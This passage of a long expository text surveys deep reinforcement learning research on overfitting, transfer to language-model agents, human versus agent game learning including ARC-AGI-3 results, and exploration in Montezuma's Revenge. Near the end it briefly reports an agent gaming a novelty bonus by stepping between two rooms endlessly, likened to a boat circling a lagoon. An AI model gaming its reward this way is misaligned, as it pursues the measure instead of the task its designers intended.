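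The share of random changes that improved a model grew with its size. Small models such as the 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 gained nothing, and the share stayed near zero at every size for models without pretraining. Gan and Isola concluded that after a large model is pretrained on varied data, many slight changes to it improve some tasks and worsen others. A search that starts from such a model only has to find one change that helps with the task at hand. Ba and colleagues found a similar pattern with ES on school mathematics problems. Cutting the number of copies from 64 to 16 lowered the average reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion.

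In 2001 Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found that random guessing could solve some benchmarks of the time, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy. Easy benchmarks also explain part of the new results. Gan and Isola attributed 19.0 percentage points of their method's gain for a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics to putting correct answers in the required format, and 12.3 to solving problems the original model had got wrong.

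## Agents that overfit to their training games

A learning method can look better than it is when its benchmark is easy or has no separate test. Researchers score an image classifier on pictures it has never seen, because a large network can get every training picture right by memorising it. Deep RL researchers usually scored an agent on the same game it had trained on, so they could not tell whether it had learned to play or only memorised what worked.

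An agent overfits when it does well in its training environments and much worse in new ones of the same kind. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formula for this. Many simulators build each starting situation, or level, from a random seed, so researchers can train an agent on *N* levels and test it on *M* others. If $G(x)$ is the agent's return on level *x*, the generalization gap is

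$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G(x_i^{\text{train}})-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}G(x_j^{\text{test}})$$

A small gap between training and test scores is a good sign only if the agent also scores well, since an agent that has learned nothing does equally badly on both.

### Memorising an Atari game

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In the emulator, each game always starts in the same state, and in almost every game the same joystick moves lead to the same result. A program can therefore score well by replaying a good sequence of moves without looking at the screen.

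In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues tested the Brute, a program that records the sequences of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison with different scoring rules, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

To expose such programs, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions. At every frame there is a probability $\varsigma$ that the emulator ignores the agent's new choice, $a_t$, and repeats the previous action:

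$$A_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma\\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma\end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ at 0.25. A sequence with 20 changes of action then has only a 0.3% chance ($0.75^{20}$) of running exactly as planned. After 50 million frames of training, the average scores included:

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
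| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

DQN learned about equally well whether or not the games were predictable. But an agent that responds to the screen can still memorise one particular level by learning what to do at each point in it.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested for overfitting with small computer-generated mazes. The agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, and the best possible score was 2.1. In the simplest type of maze, agents trained on 10 mazes scored 2.1 on those mazes and about −0.1 on new ones. Agents trained on 10,000 mazes scored 2.1 on both.

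When Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions to the training mazes, the agents that had seen only 10 mazes still scored nearly as well as before, so the test did not reveal that they had memorised the mazes. A sticky action usually pushes the agent only slightly off its route, and a network that has memorised the maze can steer it back. Sticky actions therefore often fail to expose this kind of memorisation, although they do expose a program that has memorised a list of moves. Starting the agent at a random point in the maze did not help much either. Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers should keep separate test levels even when a game includes randomness.

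They also measured how much their agents could memorise. In each training maze, they randomly made each object good or bad, so nothing an agent learned in one maze helped in another. Agents still scored 2.0 on 1,000 such mazes. Yet although this kind of network could memorise its training mazes, it generalised well when the objects had consistent values and there were enough mazes to learn from.

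### Familiar games with small changes

Many Atari cartridges came with several versions of a game, and Machado and colleagues made these versions available in the emulator. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling trained DQN on the default version of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on other versions without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents on those versions for just as long.

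| Version used for the test | Agent trained on the default version | Agent trained on this version |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, bricks hidden until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 754 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When traffic was heavier than in the default game, an agent trained on the default game did worse than one that ignored the cars and repeated the best single action, which scores 5.0. The trained agent's score with heavier traffic had risen early in training, then fallen as it became more specialised in the default game.

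Farebrother and colleagues then tried regularization, a group of techniques that discourage a network from memorising. They penalised large weights and switched off random parts of the network during training (dropout). This raised the Freeway score in heavier traffic from 0.2 to 5.8 but lowered the score in Breakout with hidden bricks from 43.4 to 31.0. Regularization helped more when the agent could then practise the new version. After another 50 million frames, the regularized Freeway agent scored 25.4 in heavier traffic, while agents trained on that version from random weights reached only 7.5 after 100 million. DQN had learned something reusable about the game, although its policy did not transfer without further training.

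An earlier experiment produced a more dramatic failure but is weaker evidence. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C, a standard deep RL algorithm, on Breakout and then moved the paddle up by a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.6 points per game when it saw only the image, and 11.1 when it also received the positions of objects. Their own system, the Schema Network, averaged 41.4. It learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans backwards from a reward. Its built-in notion of an object is part of the case for symbolic AI.

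The comparison favored A3C by averaging only its best two of five runs, while the Schema Network's scores were averaged over all five. But A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, 1/250 as many as DQN in Farebrother's experiments. Kansky and colleagues did not report how well A3C played with the paddle in its usual place, so its low score may be partly because it had never learned Breakout properly. The image-only scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

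In another of their tests, both systems trained until they stopped improving, which avoids the problem of too little training. During training, bricks of some colours earned a point and others cost one, and the colours were mixed at random. The researchers then put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, compared with 1.6 for A3C with object positions and −3.8 without them. This is fairer evidence that A3C had not learned which bricks to aim for, but the gap is smaller, and the scores had standard deviations of 4 to 8 points.

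### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI measured overfitting more systematically in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They used CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles to collect a coin, the only reward. A program can generate any number of levels. The researchers trained each agent for 256 million time steps on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested it on new levels from the same generator.

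The agents overfitted heavily with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and even with 16,000 they performed noticeably better on training levels than on new ones. Agents that got a new level in every episode, about two million in all, did best. These are large numbers for a simple game. With 4,000 levels, an agent has 64,000 steps for each, and a skilled player finishes a level in 50 to 500. The agent can therefore practise every level more than a hundred times and still do worse on new ones.

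The number of training levels an agent needs in order to generalize depends on the task, and small differences in the task's variety can change it greatly. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box, and five box positions were enough for it to handle new ones. When they added four more boxes and told the arm which one to hit, the arm still overfitted with 100 training seeds. In another task, an agent had to identify a picture by uncovering it piece by piece, and a gap between training and test performance remained even after training on 10,000 pictures.

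CoinRun was one game, so OpenAI followed it with Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) found that agents strongly overfit to small training sets in almost all of the games, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones.

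The researchers also imitated Atari by giving agents the levels in a fixed order, always starting with the first and moving on only after a success. Most agents became competent at the first several levels. But putting the levels in a random order revealed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, which an Atari-style score would not have shown.

The same experiments also produced some encouraging results for deep RL. On CoinRun, a larger network did better on new levels at every size of training set. On Procgen, multiplying the number of weights by about 16 improved both learning speed and generalization, while the small network from the original DQN hardly learned. In many Procgen games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels even raised scores on the training levels, probably because easy levels helped the agents learn skills for hard ones.

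Regularization also narrowed the gap when Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels. Penalising large weights, using dropout and covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles each helped, but replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training helped more. Cobbe and colleagues expected the effect of added randomness to vary a lot between games, which may explain why it made little difference in the maze experiments. Combining several of the methods was only slightly better than using one.

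### Overfitting to another player

An agent can also overfit to the behaviour of other agents in its environment. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on a grid, where a player earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. They repeated the training with different random seeds and had players from different runs play each other.

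On the smallest map, two players that had trained together scored an average of 30.4 points between them, while players from different runs scored 20.0, or 34% less. On the largest map, where each player saw less of the game, the total fell by 72%, from 20.2 to 5.7. All the players had trained under the same rules, with the same algorithm and for the same time. Although they were rivals, each had adapted to the behavior of the one opponent it had trained against.

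There was almost no loss in two other games, one about gathering apples and one about reaching a destination, presumably because the players did not need to respond closely to each other. As with levels, more variety in training was an effective remedy. Training each laser-tag player against a mixture of policies reduced the loss to between 5% and 15%.

### From overfitting to a limit on generality

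These results suggest an argument against the from-scratch claim. An agent trained on reward learns whatever works in its training environments. It handles new environments only after training on many similar ones, sometimes thousands of levels even for a cartoon platform game. A general AI would have to handle far more variety, and researchers can build only a limited number of environments, so deep RL will produce specialized agents.

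The first step applies to neural networks in general. Image classifiers can also memorise random labels, yet they can still recognise new photographs. The experiments support the second step well, at least for the networks and algorithms of the time.

The premise that environments will stay few is much weaker. It was already false within a single type of game in 2018, because the CoinRun generator could supply a new level for every episode. It was more plausible across different types of task, because a program that generates platform levels can't generate tasks such as preparing a tax return or holding a conversation. Somebody had to design and program each of the 16 Procgen games, and the researchers trained separate agents for each.

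Training environments are still a bottleneck. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study of language-model agents from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe interactive environments as costly to build and most public ones as narrow, covering particular websites or workflows. But that is a limit on what people have built so far, and none of the overfitting experiments shows that an agent trained on a hundred thousand types of task would fail at the next one.

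### Transfer in language models

Language models got their breadth from pretraining text, without anyone building those environments. The text covers almost every subject, so a model has some knowledge of programming, cooking and contract law before RL begins. An agent trained on Freeway from random weights had only what it learned from that game. With a language model, the question is how much RL on one task improves or damages the abilities it already has.

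For questions that a model answers in a single reply, the improvement can spread widely. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts at a time. In one run, the prompts were competition mathematics problems and a program checked the answers. In another, they were open-ended requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the replies. The scores included:

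| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| RL on mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| RL on open-ended chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Supervised training on mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 |

RL on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems contained almost no programming. RL on chat raised the mathematics score nearly as much as RL on mathematics did, although the chat training never checked answers. Most likely, the model had already learned much of this in pretraining, and RL made it better at using what it knew. Some of the programming gain may also come from learning to present answers properly, since base models have not been trained to follow instructions. Yin and colleagues ruled this out for mathematics, where nearly all the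 improvement came from fewer reasoning errors, but they did not do the same analysis for programming.

Transfer to chat was weaker. The model trained on mathematics reached less than half the chat score of the one trained on chat, probably because a program that checks only the final answer does not reward a helpful or well-written reply.

Other work also found that RL on a narrow task does little harm to a model's other abilities. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites research by Huan and colleagues in which RL on mathematics improved a wide range of other abilities, while supervised training carried over much less. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), a model's scores in mathematics, code editing and instruction following stayed level or rose slightly after RL on a single application.

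Transfer is much poorer for agents that act over many steps, whose tasks are closer to those in the older game-playing experiments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one text environment at a time and tested it on all five, which included a shopping website, a simulated household and a grid world. The model gained 15 to 65 percentage points in the environment it had trained on. The average change across the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

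The gains did carry over to harder tasks within the same environment. After training only on the easier shopping tasks, the model's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Xi and colleagues linked the poor transfer between environments to differences in the background knowledge they require, what the agent observes and which commands it can give. Mathematics and programming questions differ much less from each other in these ways, since in both the model reads a written question and writes one answer.

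These agents mostly improved a little in new environments, unlike the Freeway agent, whose score in heavier traffic fell to almost zero as it trained. In one exception, training in the grid world cut the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3.

In early experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues saw a pattern more like the one in Freeway. As RL went on, scores rose in the training environment but fell in unseen ones. Adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the agent's observations during training consistently improved its results in other environments, much as the coloured rectangles had in CoinRun. Realistic training environments were not always the best. Practice on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, carried over to a simulated science laboratory better than practice in a simulated household, although the household tasks are much more like the laboratory ones.

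In the laboratory, pretraining also had not given the model enough to start from. Its success rate there stayed near zero even after extensive RL, so Liu and colleagues had to train it on expert demonstrations before they could use the laboratory in their experiments.

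## How people and agents learn a new game

An agent may need thousands of levels to get good at a platform game, while a person usually understands it after one. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), four cognitive scientists argued that people learn faster because they work out what the objects are, how they affect each other and how to win, and then make a plan. DQN instead learns which action tends to raise the score for a given screen image.

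According to Lake and colleagues, people can learn a new game by drawing on what they already know. Part of this knowledge is what the researchers call intuitive physics. Infants as young as two months expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through other objects. People also have an intuitive psychology, which leads them to expect that other agents have goals and pursue them efficiently, so someone who watches an expert steer around the birds in a game can infer that birds are dangerous without touching one. Learning the game then consists largely of extending these ideas into a causal model, an account of what causes what. The researchers left open whether the starting knowledge is innate, but Gary Marcus, another critic of deep learning, argued that much of it must be.

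### Frostbite

Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes before time runs out. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. The player must also avoid bears and geese, can collect fish for extra points, and has to walk to the igloo once it is finished.

DQN trained on Frostbite for 924 hours (38 days), about 460 times the two hours of practice the professional games tester had, but scored less than 10% of the tester's level. A newer version that chose more carefully which stored experiences to replay reached 83%, and another that also shared weights more efficiently reached 96%. Newer versions had therefore largely fixed the poor scores by the time the critique appeared, but they still learned slowly. The version that reached 83% was at 46% after 231 hours,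 19% after 116 hours and below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

Two of the researchers, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, also tried the game. They watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and within 15 to 20 minutes of practice they had scored 7,810 and 6,710 in single games. The professional's average was 4,335. The test was informal, the two players knew what they hoped to find, and they compared single games with an average over 30 games. But they had already scored 3,520 and 4,060 after about five minutes, and random play scores 66.

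Frostbite is an extreme case, because DQN had particular trouble with it. Irpan used a fairer measure in his 2018 post, the median score across the whole set of Atari games as a percentage of the human score. Rainbow, the improved version of DQN, needed 18 million frames for its median to reach 100%. The console shows 60 frames a second, so this is

$$\frac{18{,}000{,}000}{60\times 3{,}600}\approx 83\text{ hours}$$

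of play. (DQN's 50 million training frames were every fourth frame, so on this count it used 200 million.)

In a 2017 study, Pedro Tsividis of MIT and co-workers recorded how people learn several Atari games. The group later reported in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) that people need a few minutes to play competently, while model-free agents need tens or hundreds of hours.

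### The same game with a different goal

Lake and colleagues also proposed testing players on new goals rather than on how fast they learn. A Frostbite player might be asked to die as quickly as possible, touch every ice floe exactly once, finish each level at the last possible moment, or beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. A person who knows the game can attempt any of these straight away.

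DQN would have to train again for each new goal, because its network stores the value of actions only for the ordinary score. It could not even get the lowest possible score just by choosing the action with the lowest value, since every value assumes that the agent plays well from then on. An agent with a model of the game can use the same predictions about floes and bears for every goal and only has to judge the predicted outcomes differently.

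The researchers did not run this test on DQN, but the expected result follows from how Q-learning works. They also expected a change in the colour or appearance of objects to be devastating, and A3C's poor scores in Breakout with a moved paddle are consistent with this. Hindsight Experience Replay only partly solves the problem, because its goals describe a final situation and cannot
 express "touch every floe exactly once", which depends on the whole history of play.

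### Playing without the usual clues

If people learn quickly because of what they already know, they should slow down when a game makes that knowledge useless. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues at Berkeley tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people who received no instructions finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty, playing the same game with new textures that hid what everything was, needed two minutes and 6,500 presses. An RL agent designed for sparse rewards took about 4 million actions on either version. It had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders, so changing their appearance did not slow it down.

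The main experiment used a larger game with enemies, spikes, a key and a door. The underlying game and the shortest route to the door stayed the same while Dubey and colleagues changed mostly how things looked. A different group of 120 people played each version, with these average results:

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different situations visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
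| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As two rows up, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
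| All of these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing what a key or a spike is mattered less to players than two much more general assumptions. They assumed that anything that stands out from the background is worth visiting, and that things that look alike behave alike. Players also used the pictures to work out the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were drawn as plain blocks.

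Without any clues, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay, which suggests that 20 minutes understates the difficulty.

This is strong evidence that prior knowledge accounts for much of the human advantage, though perhaps not all of it. Twenty minutes is roughly 60,000 key presses at the pace of the simpler game, while the RL agent needed 4 million actions for an easier game. But people still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left, so the experiment cannot show how much of their remaining advantage came from this knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

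### Is the comparison fair?

A reviewer of the Frostbite paper objected that people and DQN were solving different tasks, because a person comes to a new game after a long series of related problems, whereas DQN starts from scratch. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine meant to learn like a person shouldn't either.

Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student at Stanford, made the same complaint with an allegory in *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* (2018), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. A friend invites you to play a board game, and you have never played any game before. The friend tells you which moves are allowed but not what they mean or how to win. You lose thousands of games over several weeks, slowly notice some patterns, and finally, barely win. Kurenkov wrote that anyone would have asked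 for the rules, yet most RL methods learn this way. AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that used no human games, needed a day of training and thousands of lifetimes' worth of Go to reach the level where most beginners start.

The allegory shows that learning from scratch is wasteful, but AlphaGo Zero learned that way and still went on to play better than any human. Kurenkov accepted that the approach suits narrow tasks, and perhaps the very basic problems that babies face. Defenders usually argue that human advice might limit or mislead an agent. Kurenkov answered that an agent can start from demonstrations or instructions and still learn freely from data afterwards, as the original AlphaGo did.

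Defenders of deep RL can also say that people's knowledge took a long time to acquire, before they ever saw the game. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a 20-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours, so 924 hours is not much by comparison. Tsividis and colleagues likewise describe human assumptions as a product of evolution, development and culture, and say that most game-playing AI research, unlike theirs, aims to show how intelligent behaviour could arise from nothing.

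This is a reasonable defence of DQN's learning algorithm, but it gives less support to the claim that such agents lead to general AI, because people acquire knowledge once and then use it for thousands of tasks. DQN learned each game from scratch, with a separate network for each of 49 games. The networks played for about 45,000 hours in total, and none of that experience would have helped with a fiftieth game.

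### Two hours of Atari, and an agent with a theory

Agents learned much faster within a few years. In 2021 Weirui Ye and co-workers published EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it. After two hours of play per game, about as much practice as the professional tester had, its median score across 26 Atari games was 109% of the human level. In 2023 an agent called BBF reached human-level scores in the same two hours without planning ahead. The 83 hours was therefore not a limit on what deep RL could do with Atari.

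These agents still trained a new network from random weights for each game, so they lacked what Lake's group thought was missing. Two hours is also much longer than the few minutes a person needs to play sensibly.

Tsividis and colleagues went after those first few minutes by building the knowledge in. Their agent, EMPA, begins with the idea that a game consists of kinds of objects that move, pursue goals and affect each other on contact. It writes each possible set of rules, $\theta$, as a short program and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as it plays:

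$$p(\theta\mid s,a)\propto p(s\mid\theta,a)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $s$ stands for the situations EMPA has seen and $a$ for the actions it took. A set of rules becomes more probable if it predicted what happened. With ten kinds of object there are more than $3.6\times10^{37}$ possible games, so what EMPA tries matters a great deal. It plans to bring together kinds of objects it has never seen touch, because it learns the most from those contacts. It then uses the most probable rules as a simulator, breaks the goal into subgoals and searches for a way to win.

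The researchers compared it with 300 people on 90 games that are simpler than Atari but often have very sparse rewards. For a player who wins *w* of a game's *L* levels in *n* steps, they measured efficiency as

$$\kappa=\frac{w}{L}\cdot\frac{w}{n}$$

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the games, and it beat them on about two-thirds. Double DQN, a refined version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average. In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, as did the median person, while Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two and never won the others.

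The figures for Double DQN are weaker evidence against it than they appear. People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, when a standard deep RL agent is still acting at random by design, and the researchers said they did not regard Double DQN as a rival account of human learning. EMPA also started with a lot of information. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to find them in an image. Its theories were written in a subset of the language used to write the games, so a correct theory was always among those it could consider. The experiment shows that the right assumptions are enough for learning at human speed, but the researchers had to build those assumptions into EMPA.

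Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind had raised this problem in a 2017 reply to Lake's group. They agreed with the group's list of ingredients, including models of the world, but wanted agents to learn those models with as little hand engineering as possible. A programmer can write down the vocabulary of a simple video game, but nobody has a ready-made one for most of the real world.

### ARC-AGI-3

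Language models acquire much prior knowledge that no programmer wrote down, and a recent benchmark tests whether they can use it to learn an unfamiliar game. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released the benchmark in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It has 135 small turn-based games, played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player is told which keys work, but not the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers meant them to require only the kind of knowledge that Lake's group attributed to infants: objects, simple geometry and physics, and the idea that some things pursue goals.

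The score depends on how much experience a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a cap a little above 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

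The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games refers to people collectively. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people beat each game, usually out of about ten who tried. In the 25 public games, people completed only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

At the launch, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The previous summer, a much smaller network had won a preview competition with 12.58% on three hidden games. It used RL to predict which actions would change the picture, and it tried as many actions as possible, which is the opposite of how people play. The two scores come from different games, but they suggest that the knowledge in a language model was at first of little use here.

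That changed within six months. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 7.78%, on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the new model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one adapted to the model. In the foundation's results of 4 December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the adapted one (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2%.

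In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for this change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With it, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up. The adapted set-up seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people remember more than a few notes from one move to the next. The standard one is better for comparing companies' models with each other.

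With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the people who run the test had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. But the 99.9% run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers were paid about $13 for each game they tried.

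The result means less if the games were not new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs that Google's Gemini 3 had seen a lot of data from earlier versions of the test, because its reasoning used their colour code although nobody had mentioned it. The designers therefore made the private games unlike the public ones. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of life. The foundation does not regard Astra as a general AI.

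Astra's notes look very much like the causal models that Lake's group had in mind. It recorded where the objects were, how they affected each other and which moves had to come in which order, in a shorthand that it made up for each game. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Zeng and colleagues deliberately had older models do something similar. Each model wrote a game's rules as a program, tested the program against its observations and used it to plan. With this method, they scored 99% on the easier public games.

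Researchers had to give EMPA a language for describing games, whereas Astra developed its own. In 2016 Lake and colleagues thought it unclear whether full concepts of agents and goals could emerge in a network that learned purely by prediction. Astra does not quite settle this, because it was trained with RL as well as prediction. But it learned to build models of new games without a built-in theory of objects and goals, which is what Botvinick's group had hoped for.

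## Montezuma's Revenge and the problem of exploration

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in an underground temple. Deep RL agents had to discover the goal as well as reach it, a severe version of the problem that ARC-AGI-3 later posed. DQN scored zero, and the game became the standard test of exploration, which means finding rewards the agent has never received.

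### The first key

The first reward is a key worth 100 points. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a moving skull, climb up a third ladder and jump again. Opening a door with the key brings another 300 points. The first level has 24 rooms, most of them full of traps.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, pointed out that the probabilities of completing these stages multiply. An agent with a one-in-ten chance at each of five stages would complete all five once in 100,000 attempts. They estimated that random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps, or about nine hours of play at DQN's rate of fifteen actions a second.

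If a task requires ten particular choices in a row from 18 actions, random play succeeds with probability $18^{-10}$, or about 3 times in $10^{13}$ attempts. Montezuma's Revenge is easier than this because many different sequences of moves lead to the key.

Critics doubted that reward alone could teach an agent such tasks, because an agent that learns only from reward learns nothing useful until it first succeeds. If every return is zero, a policy gradient update changes nothing. In Q-learning, each target is then only a discounted estimate of later rewards, so the estimates shrink towards zero for every action.

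Salimans and Chen used a toy problem to illustrate how long random exploration can take. An agent walks along a cliff with *N* positions. At each position, one action moves it forward and the other makes it fall and start again. The only reward is at the end, and random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to find it, or about a billion for 30 positions.

### Bonuses for novelty

The most popular remedy was to pay the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. It trains on

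$$r_t=e_t+\beta\,i_t$$

where $e_t$ is the game's reward, $i_t$ is a bonus for novelty and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. In a small maze, a program can count visits to each square and let the bonus fall as the count rises. On Atari, almost every screen is new in some detail, so nearly all the counts would be zero.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and compared the probability of a screen *s* before and after the model trained on it once more. If the model behaved like a simple counter, the two probabilities would be $\rho=\hat N/n$ and $\rho'=(\hat N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving for the count gives

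$$\hat N(s)=\frac{\rho(s)\,\bigl(1-\rho'(s)\bigr)}{\rho'(s)-\rho(s)},\qquad i_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N(s_t)+0.01}}$$

For example, if one more viewing raises a screen's probability from 0.0010 to 0.0011, the pseudo-count is about 10. With $\beta=0.05$, the agent receives a bonus of about 0.016 for that screen and 0.5 for a completely novel one. Similar screens share counts, so a room does not become new again each time the skull moves.

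Within 50 million frames, an agent with this bonus consistently got through 15 rooms, and by 100 million frames one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points. This was impressive progress, since most published agents had averaged close to zero. But the bonus helps only after the agent has found something new, and the agent still depends on random actions to find it.

Two years later, OpenAI researchers made the bonus simpler. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used one network, $f$, with random weights that never change, and trained another, $\hat f$, to imitate its output on the screens the agent had seen. The bonus is the imitation error:

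$$i_t=\lVert \hat f(s_t)-f(s_t)\rVert^2$$

The error in predicting the random network's output is large only on unfamiliar screens. The output has no meaning, but it is always the same for a given screen. This avoids the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent that earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next observation can collect it forever by watching static.

Burda and colleagues saw this happen with a rival bonus based on predicting what comes next. With sticky actions switched on, the agent learned to step back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. It couldn't predict which room it would be in, so, like the boat in the lagoon, it could collect a reward endlessly.

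With random network distillation, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The best run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. An agent rewarded only for novelty, not score, found as many as 21 rooms. Most of these experiments used 1.97 billion frames each, more than a year of continuous play.

The same algorithm without a bonus averaged 2,497 points, so plain deep RL could get past the first key if it had enough experience. Burda and colleagues noted that even a random agent leaves the first room every few million steps. Raising the discount factor for the game's own rewards from $\gamma=0.99$ to 0.999 also greatly improved the scores. A reward 300 steps away counts for only 5% of its value at 0.99, but 74% at 0.999.

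They also acknowledged the limits of their novelty bonus. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key can open any one door. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed. Opening a door earns points immediately, and the novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for losing those points. The agent completed the level only occasionally, by luck. It found no rewards in Pitfall!, where they are even rarer.

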